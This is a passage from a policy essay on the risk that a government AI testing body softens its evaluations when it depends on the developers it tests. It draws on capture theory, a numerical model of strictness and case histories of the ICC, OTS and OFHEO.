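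The company's intentions make little difference. Its executives may sincerely want a strict tester and may have been glad to fix the fault, but if the testing body's managers misjudge them, the company still gets the milder report and the public loses the finding. This case doesn't fit well with Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, which requires evidence that the industry acted to bring the change about. Here the industry's only action was to support the body.

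### How companies become the main supporters

The best-known account of why regulators come to need the industry is political scientist Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes a life cycle for commissions. A scandal or crisis sets off a campaign, which leads to a law and a commission to enforce it. The young commission is eager, but the people who campaigned for it assume the problem is solved and move on, while the industry's lawyers keep showing up. As the commission matures, its members seek a quiet working relationship with the only group that still follows their work closely, and they begin to worry more about the industry's health than about the original problem. In old age the commission mostly defends its routines, and legislators see little reason to give it more money, until another scandal restarts the cycle.

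The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin from the start. In *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein (1961) wrote that people believed regulators were captured partly because the claim was so often repeated, and that scholars had rarely published detailed studies of how an industry affects its regulator. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) found significant weaknesses in both the theory of capture and the research behind it. In *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, Meier and Plumlee (1978) traced the full histories of eight American agencies. Their results went against Bernstein's prediction that agencies grow rigid, lose general support and become captured by the industry as they age.

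Another explanation is that voters lose interest. In a thesis that used agency budgets to compare theories of capture, Weingast (1978) argued that producers come to dominate an agency once the public stops rewarding politicians for acting on the issue. This can happen to an agency of any age, and it can reverse if the public starts to care again.

The US center fits Weingast's explanation better than Bernstein's because it needed the industry early on. Companies and their trade associations were already signing letters on its behalf eight months after its founding. If Weingast was right, the center's dependence on those companies should rise and fall with the political reward for supporting AI testing.

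The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) why some agencies have industry backing from the start. When a policy benefits a small group at everybody's expense, the imbalance Olson described leaves it with hardly any organised opponents. Wilson called this client politics, and expected the resulting agency to serve its client. When a policy benefits everybody at the expense of a small group, as many pollution and safety laws do, the small group fights it. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because such a law usually needs a skilled advocate who can rouse the public.

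A testing body involves both kinds of politics. Funding it is client politics, because the US center's $10 million a year costs each American about three cents, while a few developers get a government test they can mention to customers. But when the staff report a serious fault, everybody becomes slightly safer and one company faces a delay or bad press. The same company can be both a client of the center and an opponent of its most useful work. The fewer serious faults the staff report, the more the center resembles a service to the industry, and the easier it is to defend in Washington.

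Companies can be very loyal to the body that regulates them. *The politics of deregulation* recounts that President Kennedy sent Congress a bill in 1962 to bring more competition into surface transport, and that it never got out of committee in either chamber. Similar attempts failed over the next fifteen years, and *The politics of deregulation* identifies the regulated companies as the main protectors of the rules. Samuel Huntington had already described a similar relationship between the railways and the commission that regulated them.

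How much officials respond to these pressures depends partly on their ambitions. Wilson distinguished three kinds of official. Careerists expect to stay in the agency and want it to be secure, politicians hope for a higher post elsewhere, and professionals care most about the respect of others in their field. A careerist in charge of a testing body has the strongest reason to protect its supporters. A professional may worry more that other researchers will find a fault the official test missed.

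### Why officials don't give the companies everything

An official who needs an industry's support can still have reason to refuse some of what it wants. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory mathematically to show why. The official in his model wants the largest possible majority, because a larger majority means a safer job and easier dealings with the legislators who set budgets. The official can win an industry's support by letting it charge higher prices, but higher prices turn its customers into opponents.

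The official keeps allowing price increases as long as each one wins more support from the industry than it loses among customers. A small increase near the industry's most profitable price adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys customers, so the official stops below that price. Even if the industry is the only group to benefit from the regulation, it gets less than an agent working purely for it would have obtained. Peltzman also showed that the official gains by exploiting differences within each group, so some producers may do badly under a regime that favours most producers, and some customers may get a subsidised price.

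A testing body would favor a company through leniency rather than a higher price. Letting the company see a draft early pleases it and annoys almost nobody. Hiding a finding about biological weapons would please it more, but if this became public, the body's managers could lose the support of legislators, advocacy groups and security agencies. By Peltzman's reasoning, the managers would choose a level of leniency between these two.

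A testing body that relies on companies to defend it would also treat them unequally. It would lose little support by publishing a harsh report on a company with few friends in Congress, and might even please that company's competitors, so the mildest reports would go to its most useful defenders. Outsiders could spot this more easily than a general decline in strictness, by comparing reports on similar models from different companies.

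However, customers restrain Peltzman's official because they see a higher price every time they pay it. A tester's managers may lack that restraint, because nobody sees a fault that the tester failed to report, at least until it does some damage. Opposition to leniency may therefore come too late to affect the decision.

### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows when softening would tempt even officials who care only about reporting faults. Let *s* stand for strictness, from 0, where the staff report nothing serious, to 1, where they report every serious fault they can find. To keep things simple, *s* is also the number of serious findings they report each year. The body's chance of surviving from one year to the next is

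0.95 − *b*·*s*²

where *b* measures how much the body depends on the companies it tests. Even a body that reports nothing has a 5% chance of closing each year, for reasons such as a change of president. Strictness adds a further risk of *b*·*s*².

If a body has the same chance of closing every year, its expected life in years is 1 divided by that chance. A 10% chance gives ten years, for example. Multiplying the expected life by the findings per year gives the number of serious findings that the staff can expect to report before the body closes:

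*s* / (0.05 + *b*·*s*²)

The table gives the result for three levels of strictness, *s*. In the last column, support for the body falls in a straight line as strictness rises, so the yearly chance of survival is 0.95 − 0.45·*s*.

| Strictness | Low dependence (*b* = 0.05) | High dependence (*b* = 0.45) | Straight-line loss of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 6.0 findings | 3.3 findings | 1.7 findings |
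| Two thirds | 9.2 findings | 2.7 findings | 1.9 findings |
| Full | 10 findings | 2 findings | 2 findings |

When the body depends little on the companies, full strictness is best. It halves the body's expected life from twenty years to ten, but the staff report one serious fault a year, or ten in total. When the body depends heavily on the companies, full strictness gives it an even chance of closing each year, so it lasts two years on average and the staff report two faults. At one third of full strictness, it lasts ten years and they report 3.3, so officials who wanted only to report as many faults as possible would keep quiet about two out of three.

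By calculus, expected findings are highest when the risk that strictness adds, *b*·*s*², equals the background risk of 0.05. The best level of strictness is therefore one third when *b* is 0.45 and 1 when *b* is 0.05.

In the last column, where support falls in a straight line, full strictness is best again, although a fully strict body is just as likely to close as under high dependence. The results differ because of how the companies react to milder reports. Under the squared formula, going from zero to one third strictness adds only 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of closing, while going from two thirds to full strictness adds 25. Officials can therefore report the findings that add little risk year after year and avoid the ones that add a lot. When support falls in a straight line, each third adds the same 15 points, so officials have no such low-risk findings to choose, and waiting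 only gives the background risk more time to close the body.

More generally, the same calculation shows that greater strictness produces more lifetime findings as long as *s*·*r*′(*s*) − *r*(*s*) stays below 0.05, where *r*(*s*) is the added risk and *r*′(*s*) is its slope. Softening therefore increases lifetime findings only if the last bit of strictness adds considerably more risk than the average bit. If the companies are furious at the first bad report and no angrier at the tenth, officials gain nothing by being less strict.

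Officials are most tempted to go easy on companies that have a clear breaking point. Suppose the companies tolerate testing up to half strictness, which keeps the body's yearly chance of survival at 0.95, but withdraw their support beyond that, which lowers it to 0.50. Officials can then expect ten findings over the body's lifetime if they stop at half strictness, but two if they test at full strictness.

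It is hard to know which shape is realistic. A developer can fix a small fault in an afternoon, while a finding that delays its main product could cost it a lot of money. This suggests that the companies' anger rises steeply as findings become more serious. But any government report of a dangerous model could make headlines, and later reports might add little. The companies may also value a tester whose bad news people believe, in which case some strictness would gain their support.

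The counts in the table probably understate what the public loses. If anger rises steeply, the findings that officials hold back are the ones companies would mind most, and these are likely to concern the worst faults. The table also gives a finding in ten years the same weight as one today. AI changes fast, so a report today may be worth much more than a similar one later. If the staff value each year's findings at 80% of the previous year's, the best strictness under high dependence rises from one third to about four fifths. Similarly, if the body had a 25% chance each year of closing for other reasons, the best strictness would be about three quarters, because leniency would do little to keep it open.

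Managers also have to guess how much the body depends on the companies, and a wrong guess is hard to correct. Suppose dependence is low but the managers believe it is high. They choose one third of full strictness, the body lasts eighteen years on average, and the staff report six faults instead of ten. The managers will see each year the body survives as proof that their caution was necessary.

### Why AI may be prone to capture

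Several writers have argued that AI is unusually exposed to industry influence. Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that safety rules for AI have "enormous potential" for capture, even though researchers, politicians and the public all support them. Dickinson summarises Metcalf's reasons as the speed of innovation, the companies' information advantage, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. All three apply to a testing body. Its staff have to keep learning about new kinds of model, the developer knows more about each model than they do, and they have few other developers to turn to if one stops cooperating.

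Metcalf, however, mainly fears that powerful organisations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar worry and adds public fear of AI as a cause. It applies the theory of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. In the AI version, safety advocates make the moral case for rules from which companies profit. Both Metcalf and R Street are warning about too much regulation, whereas officials who fear losing a defender would scrutinise the companies too little.

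The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were mostly worried about weak rules or none at all. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

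| Channel | What the companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which dangers, standards and measures officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money and partnerships | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
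| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and contacts | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The counts show what a small, non-random group of informed people had noticed, after seeing a list that may have helped them remember. They provide little evidence about the US center, which was only a few months old at the time.

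*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles instead of interviews. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then looked for them in 100 articles. They and their colleagues had already collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They recorded 249 instances, and the most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and ways of getting around existing law. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

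How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying came up in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The articles were also hard to judge. Two people read each one independently, and they listed exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Many of the instances they counted are things companies did, such as ignoring copyright law, whether or not any official changed a decision as a result.

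Neither study was designed to detect officials who soften a report in advance. Wei and colleagues didn't discuss private threats because they considered them less relevant to the United States, and their list has no entry for officials who fear losing an ally. Birhane and colleagues had a category for economic pressure on governments, but narrowed it to explicit threats after two readers disagreed about an article. A better test would compare the center's reports on models with similar faults, some from companies that lobby for it and some from companies that don't. Outsiders have had little to compare since the reported ban on publishing CAISI's evaluations.

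### Access to the models

The staff need the companies' models as well as their political support. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists providing models for government testing before release among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. There are few such developers, and in the United States they do this under voluntary agreements.

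A company can reduce this help without ending its agreement. It can deliver a model one week before release instead of four, limit how many questions the staff may ask the model, or decline to provide a version without safeguards, which testers need to learn what the model could do in the wrong hands. Its engineers can take days to answer an email. A busy company could do any of these things for innocent reasons, so the staff can seldom tell whether it is punishing them for their last report.

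The dependence has limits. After release, the staff can use a model like any other customer, and if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can run it on their own computers without permission. But they lose the chance to find a fault before the public gets the model. Companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, as the export-control order against Anthropic's models showed. Only senior officials can issue such an order, though, and the center's staff cannot count on them to do so over a late delivery.

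Political dependence threatens the testing body's access more than anything else the companies supply. A testing body with many defenders could complain to Congress about a company that is slow to give access, or ask for a law that makes access compulsory. If that company is one of the body's main defenders, a complaint puts both access and political support at risk. The body's managers are then likely to accept a shorter test and call it adequate.

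The mandatory evaluations in OpenAI's June blueprint would partly change this, so the company was in effect lobbying to give up some of its leverage. But its proposed deadline would give some of that leverage back, since a developer could use up the time allowed for the test by answering questions slowly.

### Technical knowledge

Government testers have to ask a developer what data it used, which dangerous abilities its own staff have already seen, and which safeguards failed in earlier versions. Several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies took advantage of this, for example when OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its previous models. One expert described how companies could stonewall or slow down official inquiries. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the statistics and officials feel they are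 "just losing".

Companies can also influence what counts as a good result. Wei and colleagues include the choice of safety measures in agenda-setting, the channel their experts mentioned most. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects that industry players such as Scale AI, which worked with the American institute on model evaluation, set or helped to set many of the testing standards at the American and British institutes. A company that helps set a test can steer it away from a weakness without disputing any result.

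Bernstein thought that regulators and companies were closest on safety, where both sides seem to want the same thing. "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor or market an unsafe vaccine," he wrote in 1961. He added that when a technology is new and changing quickly, it becomes hard to distinguish regulating an industry from promoting it. Both remarks apply to AI. Testers and companies can cooperate more easily because both want to avoid disaster, but they can still disagree about how long a company should delay a profitable model because of a small chance of serious harm to other people. If testers learn most of what they know from the company's engineers, they may adopt the company's view.

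Some evidence suggests that companies do not overwhelm officials with expertise in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies in response to 40 AI-related requests and proposals. For comments of the same length, businesses provided less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let an industry control what officials know. But a testing body gets much of its information in private exchanges about a particular model, where an outside academic cannot correct what a company says.

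A company that helps the body get a larger budget also helps it hire specialists and buy computing power, so the body relies less on what the company tells it. Wei and colleagues recommend full funding for NIST partly for this reason. But managers who need the company's political support have a reason to accept its explanation when it disputes a result. More money helps only if managers let the new specialists repeat the test and report any errors in the company's explanation.

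### Staff who come from the companies and return

The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one, as Paul Christiano had, and better pay may draw them back. The tests would be worse without them because they know where to look for faults. But they may avoid offending a future employer or judge a model by the standards of their old colleagues.

The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues disagreed about how serious the revolving door between government and industry was. Two said it was not yet a major issue in AI policy. Another expected it to grow towards the scale of the defence sector once there were rules worth influencing. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either had ties to the industry or wanted to work for it later. Most of their examples concerned congressional staff and lobbyists, and none of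 the experts suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry.

Birhane and colleagues found the revolving door in 24% of their own collection of articles and 5% of the Reuters stories, which came to ten cases. Six were American, three British and one French. In four of them, the official still owned a stake in a company while in public office. These were prominent people whose moves made the news, so we can learn little from the figures about how often an ordinary tester changes jobs.

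An industry can gain influence by offering jobs even where its political support matters less. Mahoney argues in *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* that until about 1970, American industries gave political support to long-serving committee chairs in Congress in return for favourable regulation. Reforms in the 1970s weakened the chairs, and jobs after government service then became a more important way for industries to share their gains with legislators' and regulators' staff. A testing body with a secure statute and many defenders could therefore still have staff who hoped to work for the companies later.

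The prospect of a job can also make testers stricter. Someone who finds a dangerous fault that a company's own engineers missed has shown a skill that the company or a competitor would want. This incentive is strongest when the finding becomes public or at least reaches other specialists. If the managers keep reports confidential, only the developer knows how good the tester was, and a tester who wants a job there has more reason to be agreeable.

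Political dependence probably adds less to this problem than to the problem of access, because the pay gap would exist even if no company lobbied for the body. Dependence matters most when a cautious tester reports to a cautious manager. A manager who worries that next year's budget depends on the company's support has a reason to let through an overly gentle report that they might otherwise notice and send back.

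## What happened to agencies that leaned on the industries they regulated?

AI testing bodies are too new for anyone to know whether their managers will grow cautious in this way over time, but some American agencies have much longer records. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) regulated railways, and later trucking, for 108 years, and both industries came to defend it in Congress. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) lived on fees from the savings banks it supervised. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised the mortgage company Fannie Mae. When OFHEO became strict, Fannie Mae's managers turned their friends in Congress against it.

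### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, a year after the Supreme Court barred states from regulating rail traffic that crossed their borders. Farmers and merchants had campaigned for the commission because many of them depended on a single railway, which could charge what it liked. The railways fought the commission in court, and for two decades it had little power. In 1906 the farmers and merchants, with President Theodore Roosevelt's help, persuaded Congress to let the commission set maximum rates.

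*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) explains how the railways became the protectors of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them. ("Marasmus" means wasting away.) By the First World War the commission had ended the worst abuses, so merchants lost interest in it. Farmers lost political influence as cities grew, and the presidents of the 1920s showed little support for strict regulation. The railways had meanwhile accepted the commission, which needed political support to keep its budget and powers. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became attorney general, had predicted in the 1890s that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

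The railways told Congress that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was impartial, and a lawyer for one of the regulated interests wrote a book praising its work. The railways also defended its independence. In 1950 President Truman proposed to give more power to the chairmen of six regulatory commissions, whom he would appoint. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Huntington credits the railways with saving the ICC from a change that the other five commissions underwent. But he notes that the Senate also rejected the plan for the communications commission that day, by 50 to 23, so an agency could escape the change without the railways' help.

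The railways also wanted the commission to have more power, above all over their competitors. In 1932 the commission acknowledged that the demand for regulating truck rates came mainly from the railways, which wanted minimum charges rather than maximum ones, but it supported the idea anyway. Congress put trucks under the commission in 1935 and most domestic shipping in 1940, over the objections of farm organisations and most of the barge and shipping companies.

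Huntington argued that the railways got generous rates in return. The commission had refused most of their requests for general increases before the war, but after 1926 it never again refused one outright.

| Period | Freight rates | Wholesale prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 to 1929 | About 165 | About 140 |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 |

Huntington called the gap between the two the price of railroad support, but it is a rough measure. In 1920 Congress had ordered the commission to set rates that would give the railways as a whole a fair return, so the law required part of the gap. Railways also have high fixed costs, so each ton costs more to carry when traffic falls, as it did in the Depression. And by 1950 the gap had disappeared, although the railways supported the commission as much as ever. Huntington replied that regulated prices usually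 lag far behind inflation, whereas the commission had approved increases adding up to 67.6% between June 1946 and September 1951.

The commission's treatment of the railways' competitors is better evidence, because the commission applied different rules to similar cases. From 1937 to 1940, truckers who wanted to cut a rate had to prove that the cut was justified, while railways did not. The commission also required truckers' rates to cover all their costs, while railways' rates had to cover only the extra cost of carrying the load. If a hypothetical load added $60 to a carrier's costs and its share of the fixed costs was $40, a railway could charge as little as $60, but a trucker had to charge at least $100.

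The commissioners could also help the railways by not investigating them. In 1932 the main railways west of the Mississippi signed an agreement on how to settle rate disputes among themselves. Members of the commission knew about it for eleven years but did not try to learn its details or make the railways file it, as the law required. Justice Department lawyers asked the railways for a copy on 9 April 1943 and received it on 14 April. The railways filed it with the commission the same day, cancelled it on 23 April, and later faced an antitrust suit over it. Of eleven major antitrust cases that the department brought against transport companies between 1935 and 1948, only one began with information from the commission.

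As a result, the public faced higher freight charges and had fewer alternatives to the railways. The number of ships in the coastal trade fell from 235 in 1939 to 78 in 1949, partly because the war had suspended the service and moved the cargo onto trains. But Huntington found that the commission then did almost nothing about the low rail rates that kept the cargo there.

He thought the commission was also worse off. It had alienated truckers, barge operators, farmers and several other government departments, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 74% of cases in the late 1940s, down from 93% a decade earlier. He wanted Congress to abolish it as an independent agency and give its work to the Commerce Department. In a later exchange, *The ICC Re-examined*, he observed that his critic, Williams, disputed where the regulatory work should go but did not defend the commission's existence.

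Huntington was right about the commission's troubles but did not foresee that the truckers would become its next ally. In 1952 they wanted to break it up, and until the mid-1930s they had opposed federal regulation altogether, according to the Cato Institute. Yet the commission also protected them from newcomers. The economist Thomas Gale Moore, writing for Econlib, says that between 1940 and 1980 a company could hardly get permission to carry goods on a new route if an existing carrier objected. By the 1970s such permissions were selling for hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and their owners stood to lose that money if Congress let anyone enter the industry. By then the industry was largely content with regulation, Mabley and Strack recall in *Deregulation*. The Teamsters, the drivers' union, also had an interest in keeping regulation, because regulated companies paid union members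 about 50% more than comparable workers earned elsewhere.

Moore reports that shipping goods exempt from the commission's control cost customers 20 to 40% less than shipping the same goods under it. Some of the rules were also wasteful. A company that held the right to drive from Cleveland to Buffalo and bought the right to drive from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, a long detour.

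The truckers lost their protection after Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter appointed commissioners who favoured competition, and the commissioners began to relax the rules themselves. The truckers' association and the Teamsters fought the 1980 reform bill and kept some controls, but Moore thinks Congress passed it largely because the commissioners would otherwise have gone ahead alone. Carter predicted that the bill would save consumers up to $8 billion a year, according to The Trucker.

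Rates for full truckloads fell by about a quarter in real terms between 1977 and 1982. Moore, who favoured deregulation, counts this as a success. Breen, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry* (1982) that a recession had begun at about the same time, which made the reform an imperfect experiment. The truckers' association had been one of the ICC's main defenders, but within a few years it had become an opponent. It challenged the commission's new rules on entry in court, as a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, records.

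The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) lasted another fifteen years. Its staff shrank only slightly between 1948 and 1978, from 2,301 to 2,168. By 1993 it had 647 employees, according to Hogue (2024), in *Abolishing a Federal Agency*. The leaders of the congressional transport committees still supported the commission, so its opponents used the yearly spending bills to cut its budget. In 1995 the railways' chief lobbyist told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the ICC was "going out of business". The House passed its bill to close the commission by 417 votes to 8. A small new board in the Transportation Department took over most of its remaining duties.

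### The Office of Thrift Supervision

There is less evidence that the industry campaigned to protect the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which depended on it mainly for money. Congress created the OTS inside the Treasury in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed, to license and supervise thrifts, which are banks that mostly lend for houses. The thrifts paid its costs through fees. A lender that disliked its regulator could apply for a different kind of charter and take its fees to another regulator.

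Washington Mutual (WaMu) was the largest thrift in the country, with more than $300 billion in assets. Its fees made up 12 to 15% of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. The OTS would have lost that income if WaMu had switched to a charter supervised by another agency.

In March 2007 Countrywide Financial, one of the largest mortgage lenders, changed regulators by giving up its national bank charter for a thrift charter, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The switch alone doesn't prove that Countrywide wanted gentler supervision, and it came too late for the OTS to be responsible for most of the company's bad loans. But every official at the agency could see from it that a large lender was able to choose its regulator.

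*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a two-year investigation by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified serious problems at Washington Mutual (WaMu) between 2004 and 2008. They criticised the bank's lending, house appraisals, risk management and the securities it issued. Each time, WaMu promised to make the changes they asked for, then failed to do so. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. OTS managers also resisted, and sometimes obstructed, examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured WaMu's $188 billion in deposits.

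The problem was the examiners' superiors, who were reluctant to use formal powers even after years of serious deficiencies and treated the banks as "constituents". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the examiners as frustrated and demoralised because they could not get their superiors to act. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said the agency had overseen WaMu "on a collaborative basis, not a regulatory basis".

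WaMu collapsed in September 2008. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank, which spared the deposit insurance fund a loss, but shareholders lost their entire investment, and investors around the world held mortgages that WaMu should never have made. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed weak rules and infighting between agencies as well as feeble oversight. The fall in house prices also hurt lenders that had other regulators. *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (2010), the Treasury inspector general's testimony on WaMu's failure, traces the start of the crisis to when house prices stopped rising and borrowers could no longer refinance their loans. Stricter supervision might have left WaMu smaller and sounder when that happened, but it could not have prevented the crisis.

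Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks. The subcommittee had held its hearings on WaMu that April, three months before the act became law, but didn't publish its 650-page report until 2011. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* summarises that report as a finding of regulatory capture.

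### Fannie Mae and OFHEO

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders so that the lenders can make new loans. Congress chartered it, but private shareholders owned it, and by the early 2000s it was the second-largest borrower in the world, after the US government. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), within the Department of Housing and Urban Development, to supervise Fannie Mae and its smaller rival, Freddie Mac. The two companies paid for the office, but Congress decided each year how much it could spend.

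OFHEO needed allies on the appropriations committees, where Fannie Mae had many. Its early supervision did the company little harm. OFHEO (2006) later announced that Fannie Mae employees had manipulated the company's accounts from 1998 to 2004 so that senior executives would receive bonuses. OFHEO was supervising the company throughout that period, but its delay in detecting the manipulation does not prove that its examiners were lenient, because they may have lacked the staff or skill to notice.

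Then OFHEO turned strict and opened a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. In its final report, OFHEO described how the company's senior managers had tried to interfere. They told the company's lobbyists to use their contacts among congressional staff to get a member of Congress to request an investigation of how OFHEO was conducting the examination. They also told the lobbyists to use those contacts to get a clause added to a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's budget until it had a new director.

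CFO (2006) reported that the staff of Christopher Bond, the Missouri senator whose subcommittee handled the housing department's budget, worked with Fannie Mae's lobbyists on language in the 2004 spending bill that prepared the way for one inquiry. Another began after Bond wrote to the department's inspector general to ask whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information to the press. The lobbyists had apparently drafted the letter.

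OFHEO's staff had an interest in dramatizing these findings, which describe an attack on their own agency, but the account is specific. Although Fannie Mae was hostile and OFHEO's budget was vulnerable, the agency went ahead with the examination and published a damning report. In May 2006 Fannie Mae agreed to pay $400 million in a settlement with OFHEO and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Richard Baker, who chaired a subcommittee of the House Committee on Financial Services, said at a hearing that the findings seemed to vindicate OFHEO's work over the years.

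By then, the public had relied for six years on false accounts from a company that financed much of the housing market. We don't know how much sooner a better-protected regulator would have caught the problem. OFHEO's leaders thought the yearly budget vote was a weakness, and in 2006 the agency backed a bill for a new regulator that would not depend on appropriations. Congress created one, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in July 2008 and merged OFHEO into it. That September, the new agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep them from collapsing.

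### The same banks under two supervisors

Histories like these can't show how a different regulator would have treated the same company, but a study of American banks comes much closer. Banks with a state charter have two supervisors, the state's own banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. By law, state and federal examiners take turns at the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) used this rotation to compare how strict the two groups were.

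The rotation avoids a problem with most such comparisons, which is that state examiners might give better ratings because they supervise healthier banks rather than because they are more lenient. Both sets of examiners visited the same banks under the same rules, and neither chose the year of its turn. The sample covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Examiners visited each bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition, and rated it from 1, the best, to 5. The main analysis left out banks rated 4 or 5, but Amit Seru, one of the economists, said that including them did not change the results.

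Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. In the first version of their paper, from January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital under federal supervision.

The federal examiners might have been too harsh. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that the more lenient a state's examiners had been with a bank, relative to the federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that at least some of the state examiners were excusing real problems. However, weak banks also give examiners more to disagree about, which makes the evidence less conclusive.

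Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation between versions. In the January 2012 abstract, they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013 they attributed the gap to state officials' greater concern for the local economy, which might suffer if a bank had to stop lending, and to the states' smaller budgets and fewer qualified staff. They found no support for what they called the corruption hypothesis, which included the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

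The best evidence here shows that two public bodies can apply identical rules with very different strictness, but it only weakly supports the idea that industry influence caused the difference. It is hard to tell whether concern for the local economy reflects industry influence, because a state official may worry about a town's jobs unprompted or may have heard about them mainly from the town's bankers.

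### How far the three histories can be trusted

People remember the ICC, the OTS and OFHEO because things went wrong. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, explained that his subcommittee chose WaMu as its case history to show how lenders had loaded up on risk. A bank whose regulator had quietly limited its risks would not have served that purpose.

Choosing cases because they became scandals can make dependence on an industry look dangerous even if it makes no difference. Suppose that 40 agencies lean on the industries they regulate and five of them fail badly, while 60 do not and eight of them fail badly. The failure rate is about 13% in both groups, but a writer who looked for scandals involving industry-backed agencies would find only the first five. Measuring the risk requires following both kinds of agency, including those that never have a scandal. Meier and Plumlee's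 histories of eight agencies were a step in that direction.

The agencies also depended on their industries in different ways. The railways gave the ICC political support but very little money, since Congress funded the commission. That makes the ICC the closest of the three to the US center's situation. But its favours to the railways are also the easiest to explain by something other than dependence, because Congress had told the commission to look after the railways' finances. WaMu paid the OTS and could have stopped by changing its charter. If a lender's threat to leave makes a regulator lenient, the OTS is weak evidence about an agency whose companies only lobby for it.

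Industry support did not save the ICC or the OTS in the end, but officials still have good reason to protect such support because it can last for decades. The ICC survived for about seventy years after it turned to the railways, and fought off several plans to reduce its independence. An official deciding whether to offend the industry in 1935 would have been thinking about the next few budgets, and the railways' support was worth having over that period. It lost its value only after the reforms of 1980 had left the commission with few favours to give. The OTS lost its protection much faster because its largest client failed in a public disaster. By then few members of Congress wanted to defend the agency, whatever the other thrifts thought of it.

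OFHEO is a counterexample. Its staff finished their examination even though the agency had a vulnerable budget and no support from the company it supervised. Officials can evidently resist this kind of pressure, but we can't infer from one success how many other examinations ended early or never began.

### What carries over to a testing body

The Interstate Commerce Commission could set prices for railways and truckers, exempt them from antitrust law and keep newcomers out of the market. An AI testing body without licensing power can do none of this, so AI companies have less to gain from capturing it and less reason to fight for its survival. This would change if Congress made its evaluations compulsory, because a slow or expensive test could then delay a rival's product.

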